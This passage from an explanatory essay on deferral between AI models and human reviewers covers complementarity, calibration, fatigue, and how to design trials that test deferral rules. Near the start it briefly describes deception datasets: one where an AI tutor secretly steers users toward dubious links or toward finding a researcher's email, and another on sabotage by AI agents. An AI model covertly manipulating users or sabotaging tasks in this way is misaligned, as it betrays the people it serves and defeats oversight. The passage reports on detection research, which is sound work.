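In Hidden Agenda, one of the deception datasets, participants read a conversation with an AI tutor and judged whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In the deceptive conversations, the tutor had secretly tried to get the user to do something such as click on a dubious link. On 60 test conversations, the participants' majority judgement was more accurate than the model (83.3% against 81.7%), but the average individual was less accurate (77.8%).

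Whether humans are more accurate than the AI depends on how many of them judge each conversation. Randomly deferring 20% of conversations raises expected accuracy from 81.7% to 82.0% if three people judge each deferred conversation, but lowers it to 80.9% if only one person does. A panel of three also takes three times as much human work, so an evaluator who reports $a_H$ for the panel should count three reviews per deferral.

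The majority's lead over the model is one conversation out of 60, which is far too small to show that it would hold on others. Pooling judgments also doesn't always help, because a majority vote makes an error more likely on cases that most people get wrong. On SHADE-Arena, a dataset about sabotage by AI agents, individuals were right 43.8% of the time and the majority 42.2%.

Hidden Agenda may still allow complementarity, because the people and the model made very few of the same errors. The people caught attempts at social manipulation that the model missed, such as coaxing the user into finding a researcher's email address, while the model caught the technical threats that the people missed.

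### Why confidence alone offers no guarantee

Better-calibrated confidence scores would not solve the whole problem. A party is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answer is yes, so that the answer is yes in 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% chance of yes. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider two or more perfectly calibrated parties who answer yes-or-no questions. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities for a case into one answer. Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every possible setting. They prove that every reliable strategy essentially always follows the same party.

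The only real exception is a party that gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1; even 0.95 is not enough. A calibrated party that is certain is always right, so the others can safely defer to it.

A small example shows how confidence can mislead. Suppose a model and a human answer 100 questions:

| Questions | Correct answer | Model's probability of "yes" | Human's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
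| 60 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 15 | No | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 15 | No | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The model and the human are both calibrated. The model gives a probability of 0.8 on 75 questions, 60 of which have the answer yes, and 0.4 on the other 25, 10 of which have the answer yes. The same counts hold for the human, so each is right on 75 of the 100 questions. But whenever they disagree, the more confident one is wrong, so following the more confident one gives only 60 correct answers, as does averaging their probabilities.

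Random deferral would have an expected accuracy of 75% at every rate. In general, its expected accuracy never falls below that of the less accurate party. The theorem does not rule this out because it covers only deterministic strategies. No deterministic way of combining calibrated probabilities can offer the same guarantee without giving up on collaboration. However, random deferral never achieves complementarity in expectation.

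The strategies in the example lack information about how the two parties' errors are related. A rule fitted to past cases could follow the less confident party whenever the two disagree, and would then be right on 90 questions. Peng and colleagues name learning to defer as a way around their result because it uses data on both parties' predictions and the true outcomes. Collaboration can also work when errors are independent, as when a jury's majority is more accurate than its members, but nobody can guarantee that a person and a model err independently.

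The theorem shows that any strategy that really combines the parties does worse than every one of them alone in some setting, but it doesn't show that such settings are common. The systems that Xu and colleagues tested used confidence and did no harm on the full test set. But an organisation that relies on confidence without checking it against outcomes has no protection if its cases resemble those in the table.

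### Choosing how many cases to defer

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) present CoMatch, a system that assigns patients to appointments and decides how many to defer to a person. In each task, 20 patients needed places in ten time slots with room for two each, and the goal was to maximise the expected number who would attend. CoMatch made the assignments it was most confident about and deferred the other b patients.

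CoMatch searches for the best b by trying different values over many tasks, favouring those that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. The candidate values include b = 0, where the algorithm decides everything, and b = 20, where the person does. The best candidate therefore performs at least as well in expectation as either party alone. This guarantee is weaker than complementarity as defined above, because it allows a tie.

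In the study, 800 participants completed 6,400 tasks with between 5 and 20 patients deferred. Performance peaked at 18 deferred patients, where it was better than that of either the algorithm or the participants alone. But the top 40% of participants did best with 20 deferred, which meant that humans alone were the optimal system for this group and there was no complementarity.

The peak at 18 may have more to do with workload than with the choice of patients. Participants had two minutes per task, and more of them left patients unassigned as b rose. The researchers placed those patients in the remaining slots at random. Participants who always finished did nearly as well as possible even with all 20 patients. The study has no condition in which the algorithm takes two randomly chosen patients, so its results don't show whether choosing the two by the algorithm's confidence helped or whether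 people mainly benefited from having two fewer. In the latter case, random deferral at a rate of 90% might have been more accurate than humans alone. It could do so only because the assumption that human answers don't change fails here.

The people's advantage also came from the design, which showed them each patient's true chance of attending each slot but gave the algorithm estimates based on less information. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues consider such an advantage realistic, and remark that without one, complementarity may not be worth pursuing.

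### What past experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of the humans alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis combines studies with different measures by expressing differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

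| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against humans alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where humans were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people, but the combination did not achieve complementarity. However, where humans were more accurate than the AI, the combinations typically outperformed either alone, as the last two rows show. This is also the situation in which random deferral is useful.

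This result comes mostly from assistance rather than deferral. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the person, rather than a deferral rule, chose when to rely on the AI. The result is therefore not evidence that deferral rules achieve complementarity when humans are better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. Only three of the experiments divided sub-tasks between people and AI in advance, which is closer to deferral. Their average effect was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion either way.

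Two tasks studied by the same research team had contrasting results. In classifying images of birds, the AI alone was right on 73%, people alone on 81% and people with the AI on 90%. Choosing at random between the AI's answer and a person's could not give an expected accuracy above 81%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right on 73%, people alone on 55% and people with the AI on 69%. Replacing the AI's answer with a person's on a randomly chosen 22% of reviews would also give an expected accuracy of about 69%. People were more accurate with the AI's help than without it, but their final decisions give no evidence that they knew when to overrule it.

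The effects varied widely between experiments, and the averages may partly reflect the experiments' design. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, argues that study designs have made it harder for people to learn to adapt how they work with AI. If so, results might improve if participants worked with AI for longer and received feedback.

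### Why studies should publish the humans-alone score

Deferral studies often report results for the model alone and for random deferral but not for humans alone, so readers cannot check for complementarity. The DeCCaF experiments in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, for example, do not report the cost of errors when the nine analysts decide everything. A complementary system must have a lower error cost than either the classifier or the analysts alone. At the 5% alert rate with λ = 0.057, the error cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 for the classifier, 4.0 for random assignment and 3.4 for DeCCaF.

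The random baseline makes it possible to work this out. The classifier received a tenth of the alerts and the analysts the rest, so if the analysts' average cost is $c_H$,

$$4.0 = 0.1 \times 4.58 + 0.9\,c_H,$$

which gives a $c_H$ of about 3.9. By this estimate, DeCCaF beat the analysts alone and was complementary.

A separate table in the paper, which lists how often the analysts made each kind of decision, suggests the opposite. In this scenario, they wrongly declined the applicant in 25.0% of decisions and missed a fraud in 1.9%. Their cost per 100 decisions is 25.0 × 0.057 + 1.9, or about 3.3, slightly less than DeCCaF's 3.4. If that figure were right, the analysts alone would have done at least as well as DeCCaF.

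The two figures probably describe different sets of alerts. In the table of decisions, 11.3% of the alerts are fraudulent. In the test results, declining every alert costs 4.79. At 0.057 per wrongly declined customer, that means about 84 of every 100 alerts were legitimate and 16 were fraudulent. The analysts missed about 17% of the frauds and wrongly declined about 28% of the legitimate applicants. At 16% fraud, those error rates give a cost of about 4.0, close to the 3.9 from the random baseline. So DeCCaF probably did beat the analysts in this scenario, though this conclusion depends on several inferences made to replace one missing number.

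By the same calculation, DeCCaF's cost is lower than the analysts' in four of the other five scenarios. In the fifth, with a 5% alert rate and λ = 0.0114, the analysts' estimated cost is 0.78 and DeCCaF's cost is 0.79, too close to tell which is lower given the uncertainty in both.

Even a clear win over these analysts would not show what the classifier contributed, because the figure of 3.9 assumes that alerts go to analysts at random. An all-human team in which each alert went to the best-suited analyst might cost less than 3.9, and perhaps less than 3.4. A study of a human-AI team therefore needs two scores for humans alone, one with random assignment and one with the same learned matching the full system uses. Because the analysts were simulated, the DeCCaF researchers could have calculated both without recruiting anyone.

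## How human accuracy changes with the cases people receive

Most tests of deferral rules use stored human answers. People label every case once, usually with no model involved, and when a rule defers a case, the evaluator looks up the stored answer. This lets an evaluator score any number of rules without collecting new answers, but it assumes that people would answer a case the same way however it reached them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, point out that most earlier work on deferral makes this assumption, and their experiment with 198 participants contradicts it.

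Let $H_i^{\text{ran}}$ be 1 if the human gets case i right when it arrives through random deferral at rate r, and let $H_i^{\text{rule}}$ be the same when it arrives through a deferral rule at that rate. The rule's gain over random deferral is then

$$A_{\text{rule}} - E[A_{\text{random}}] = \operatorname{Cov}(D,\,H^{\text{ran}}-M) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\,\big(H_i^{\text{rule}}-H_i^{\text{ran}}\big).$$

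The covariance is the gain from choosing which cases to defer. The sum is the change in people's performance on those cases when the rule, rather than chance, fills their queue. Using stored answers sets the sum to zero. In the batch of 1,000 cases from the earlier sections, 170 of the humans' stored answers are right on the 200 cases that rule A defers. If a queue of difficult cases wore people down and they got only 160 right, rule A's accuracy would be 84% instead of 85%, and its gain over random deferral would be 2.4 points instead of 3.4.

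### Workload and fatigue

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulate a person whose accuracy depends on n, the number of cases they have handled in a session:

$$w(n)=\begin{cases} w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\,(n/n_1)^2 & \text{if } n\le n_1\\[4pt] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(n-n_2)}} & \text{if } n>n_1\end{cases}$$

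A person's accuracy rises from $w_0$ to $w_{\text{peak}}$ during a warm-up of $n_1$ cases, then falls towards $w_{\text{base}}$, with the steepest decline around case $n_2$. The person does not tire from cases the model decides, and recovers only between sessions.

With fatigue of this kind, accuracy under random deferral no longer follows a straight line as the deferral rate rises. In one of the paper's example curves, human accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and then falls towards 50%. The table applies this curve to a session of 200 CIFAR-100 images, using the paper's model, which classifies 65% of images correctly.

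| Deferral rate | Human accuracy on deferred images | Random deferral's expected accuracy | Straight line between the endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 20% | 93.9% | 70.8% | 66.4% |
| 50% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 68.6% |
| 80% | 77.7% | 75.2% | 70.7% |
| 100% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

Random deferral at a rate of 50% beats both the model alone and the human alone by a wide margin. The gain comes from letting the person stop before they get tired, not from which images they receive. The earlier proof that random deferral cannot achieve complementarity in expectation does not apply here, because it assumed fixed human answers.

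Zhang and colleagues' method, FALCON, uses reinforcement learning to train a deferral rule based on each image and the person's workload so far. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over all deferral rates, was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best of four rival methods, which did not include random deferral. Zhang and colleagues also found that learned rules beat both the human and the model at intermediate deferral rates under normal and rapid fatigue, but not when the person's accuracy stayed high. They interpret this as support for adaptive collaboration, but random deferral can produce the same pattern, as the table shows.

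In this simulation, a person's chance of error depends on how many images they have handled, not on which ones. Two rules that defer the same number of images in a session therefore get the same expected number of correct answers from the person. Fatigue changes the scores of the rule and the random baseline equally, and the gap between them comes from the images each leaves to the model. Real people may well tire faster on hard cases, which would lower the accuracy of a rule that selects hard cases more than that of random deferral. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation does not include this effect.

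The decline in human performance is realistic. The paper compares its curves with a study of mammogram readers whose recall (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings.

### Changes over time

An expert's accuracy can also change with the time of day, regardless of how many cases they receive. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

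If the expert's accuracy depends only on the time of day and random deferral spreads cases evenly over the day, the line for random deferral stays straight, and its slope depends on the expert's average accuracy over the day. A learned rule can rise above this line just by deferring more cases when the expert is fresh, so the random control has to match the rule's timing, as it does for a changing team.

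Mou and colleagues trained rules that take time into account and compared them with an ordinary learned rule. They used simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators over sequences of 50 photographs. One version, which uses a recurrent network to carry information forward from earlier steps, reached 93.7% accuracy with the expert modeled on the first annotator, compared with 90.4% for the ordinary rule. The gains with the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points.

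The researchers then replayed each annotator's 200 actual answers in their original order. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance with so few answers. Replaying answers is more realistic than simulating them, but each annotator had labelled every image in the session, so the replay can't show how accurate they would have been at the end if the model had labelled half the images.

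In another experiment, with chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues based the expert's decline on a study of radiologists' fatigue, but amplified it to make differences between methods visible. The average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.792 to 0.836, though the size of that improvement partly reflects the amplification. None of these comparisons held the deferral rate fixed or included random deferral, so they show the value of tracking time but not the total gain from selecting which cases to defer.

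### A harder mix of cases

Bondi and colleagues had volunteers and a model decide whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. On the images they used to tune their system, individual volunteers were right on 96.1% and the model on 97.2%. The deferral rule sent people the images whose model scores fell within a chosen range, about 1% of the total. On the test set, the model was right on 97.8% of the images that weren't deferred and 57.7% of those that were.

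The participants judged 80 of the deferred images, which the researchers had selected so that the model was right on exactly half. With no message about the model, participants were right on 58.4%. The fall from 96.1% doesn't reflect difficulty alone, because the people were different and the sample was balanced. But people clearly found many of the images that were hard for the model hard too. Among participants who did not see the model's prediction, accuracy was 66.3% on images the model got right and 50.5% on those it got wrong.

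Stored answers can capture this kind of difficulty because they show which cases people got wrong. They don't show whether people would answer the same case differently if the cases around it changed. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a setting where such a change is likely. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Overall, 65.4% of the statements were true, but when the AI decided the ones it was confident about, only 57% of the rest were true.

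Without seeing any individual AI assessments, people were right on 68.9% of the full mix and about 64% of the harder queue. Part of the difference comes from the base rate, because answering "true" every time would score 65.4% on the full mix and 57% on the harder queue. The researchers told participants the share of true statements in each queue, so a person who is unsure about a statement may sensibly answer "true" in one queue and "false" in the other. Random deferral keeps the original mix, so the change in base rate affects the rule's score but not the random line.

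### What people are told about the deferral

Bondi and colleagues varied whether participants were told that the model had deferred an image and whether they saw the model's prediction. Each participant judged 20 images under each of the four combinations. The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the paper's averages.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.4% |
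| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 58.9% |

Telling people only about the deferral raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants inferred the images were difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not record response times that could test this. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy. On images the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, well below chance.

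At a deferral rate of 20%, a 3.5-point change in human accuracy changes the system's accuracy by 0.7 points, about a fifth of rule A's selection gain. The messages people see with deferred cases can also change their accuracy, under either a rule or random deferral. If people in the random condition get no message, a rule may look better only because its message made people more careful. Telling them that the case was hard for the model would be false for most random cases. A neutral message saying that the system has deferred the case to them is accurate in both conditions, although it may lose the benefit of warning people about difficult cases.

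Bondi and colleagues warn that these effects may go in a different direction on other tasks. The two wildlife experts who took the same survey benefited from the deferral message but differed from the other participants in some respects.

### Automating, assisting or handing over

A system can also show people the AI's prediction on the cases they decide. How people use the prediction affects both their accuracy and which cases are best to send them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured this with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true.

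| Who decides | What people see about each statement | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| People decide everything | No AI estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | AI estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | No AI estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | AI estimate | 74.9% |

The last system achieves complementarity, since it is 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and beats the people by more. It hands over about 45% of statements to people. If workload made no difference, handing over the same share at random, with the AI's estimates visible, would give about 72.8% accuracy, so choosing which statements to hand over adds roughly two points. Showing people the estimates on the statements they received added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

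Seeing the AI's estimates reduced people's effort most when the AI was confident. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the probability at 50%. A rule that keeps cases where the AI is confident away from people avoids most of this loss of effort. Random deferral gives people many of these cases, so its human accuracy must be measured with people who see the same mix of predictions.

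Stored answers from unaided people would have predicted these results badly. In another condition, the AI gave one of three broad signals. From unaided answers, Agarwal and colleagues calculated an expected accuracy of 61% when the AI signaled that a statement was probably false and 74% when it signaled that a statement was probably true. People who saw these signals scored 73% and 78%, respectively.

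People can add less accuracy when the model is better. Assuming that people respond to predictions as before, the researchers estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web access would score 86.4% alone, and that handing over the 13.9% of statements best suited to deferral would add 0.4 percentage points.

AI assistance was less helpful to professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

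The researchers attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treating it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. The best design in that study gives most cases either to a radiologist without AI help or to the AI alone. Confidence-based deferral with the prediction still on screen would do nearly the opposite, because it shows people predictions mainly in cases where seeing them is likely to do harm.

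### Random deferral as a live experiment

Running random deferral with real people avoids the problems of stored answers. Random assignment makes the deferred and retained cases alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. Human accuracy on the deferred cases minus model accuracy on the retained ones is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average human advantage under the conditions of the trial.

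This comparison requires the true outcome for both groups. A bank never learns whether an applicant it declined would have committed fraud, so comparing only accepted applications could favour whichever party declines more of the doubtful ones. The bank could instead have a separate panel judge a random sample from each group without knowing who made the decision. The radiology study used the combined judgement of five experienced specialists as its standard, because most of the conditions it covered have no definitive test.

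To detect a difference between 88% and 80% accuracy with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.88\times0.12+0.80\times0.20)}{0.08^2} \approx 325$$

cases. The groups need not be equal. A batch of 1,000 with 200 deferred cases has about 84% power if the bank obtains all 1,000 outcomes. Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect, and distinguishing 82% from 80% takes about 6,000 cases per group.

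If the bank also records what the model would have answered on the deferred cases, it can compare the model and the humans on the same cases. With the pattern of errors in the example batch, about 290 deferred cases are enough for this comparison, and the bank needs no outcomes for retained cases.

A trial at one deferral rate gives one point on the random curve. If people tire as they receive more cases, their average advantage at 20% is a poor guide to their advantage at 60%. To trace the curve, an organisation can randomise the rate, for instance by assigning some days to 20% and others to 40%. It should treat days as the units of the experiment, because how tired the staff are on a given day affects all of that day's cases.

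### Estimating the effect of a rule after the fact

Organisations often have records only from a rule that deliberately chose which cases to defer. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) treats deferral like the drug in a medical trial, with the correctness of the final answer as the outcome. What an organisation can learn from these records depends on whether they include the model's answers on deferred cases.

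If they do, and the true outcomes are known, averaging $H_i - M_i$ over the deferred cases gives the human lead on those cases. Calculating the rule's selection gain also requires the random sample of reviews described earlier.

If the model's answers on deferred cases are missing, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design. Suppose the rule defers every case with a score above 0.7. Cases scoring 0.69 and 0.71 should be nearly alike, so a jump in accuracy at 0.7 estimates the effect of deferring cases near that threshold. The jump is the slope of the accuracy-deferral curve at the current deferral rate. The bank can use it to judge whether deferring slightly more cases would raise accuracy, but not whether the rule beats random deferral.

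The design assumes that human and model accuracy would each change smoothly with the score near the threshold. This assumption fails if staff move particular cases across the threshold, or if another procedure changes at the same score. Both analyses also assume that deferring one case does not affect the outcome of another. Fatigue violates this assumption, as does any shared queue where a long review leaves less time for the next case.

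### Keeping a small random share

After adopting a learned rule, an organisation can keep sending people a few randomly chosen cases to compare analysts fairly, as the DeCCaF researchers suggested. Mou and colleagues give another reason to do this. A system has data on an expert's accuracy only from deferred cases, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when that expert recovers.

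Using pure random deferral to get this information causes avoidable errors. In the example batch, replacing rule A with random deferral would cause 34 more errors per 1,000 cases, and these would fall on people whose cases the bank could have recognised as difficult. In the Serengeti test set, random deferral at 1% would leave about 1,280 of the 1,297 recognisably hard images with a model that gets more than two fifths of them wrong. That may be tolerable in a wildlife survey, but a hospital would need a strong reason to do the same with X-rays. A short trial is easier to defend before there is a reliable rule for which cases the model should hand over.

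The organisation can avoid most of the harm by still deferring the difficult cases and adding a random sample of the cases it would otherwise keep. Weighting human accuracy in each group by that group's share of all cases gives human accuracy over the whole batch. For rule A, this is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 88.75% = 88%. If the bank has no spare capacity and uses 20 of its 200 reviews for the sample, it makes about four more errors per 1,000 cases, assuming the 20 cases that lose their review are typical of those rule A defers. It would probably make fewer extra errors if it dropped the lowest-ranked cases.

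Twenty random reviews a day are too few to track each analyst's accuracy closely. Estimating one analyst's accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 160 cases. If fifty analysts share the reviews, each gets two a week and needs about a year and a half to reach 160. If the bank instead pools the results across the team and divides the reviews equally between early and late morning, it could detect within about a month a drop in accuracy as large as the one in the mammogram study.

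The sample still measures how people handle ordinary cases within a difficult queue. Their accuracy might be higher or lower if they handled only ordinary cases all day, so a bank considering an all-human process would need to test that process separately. How the bank uses the results also affects staff. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use records of each person's accuracy for surveillance, and recommend using them only for deferral decisions.
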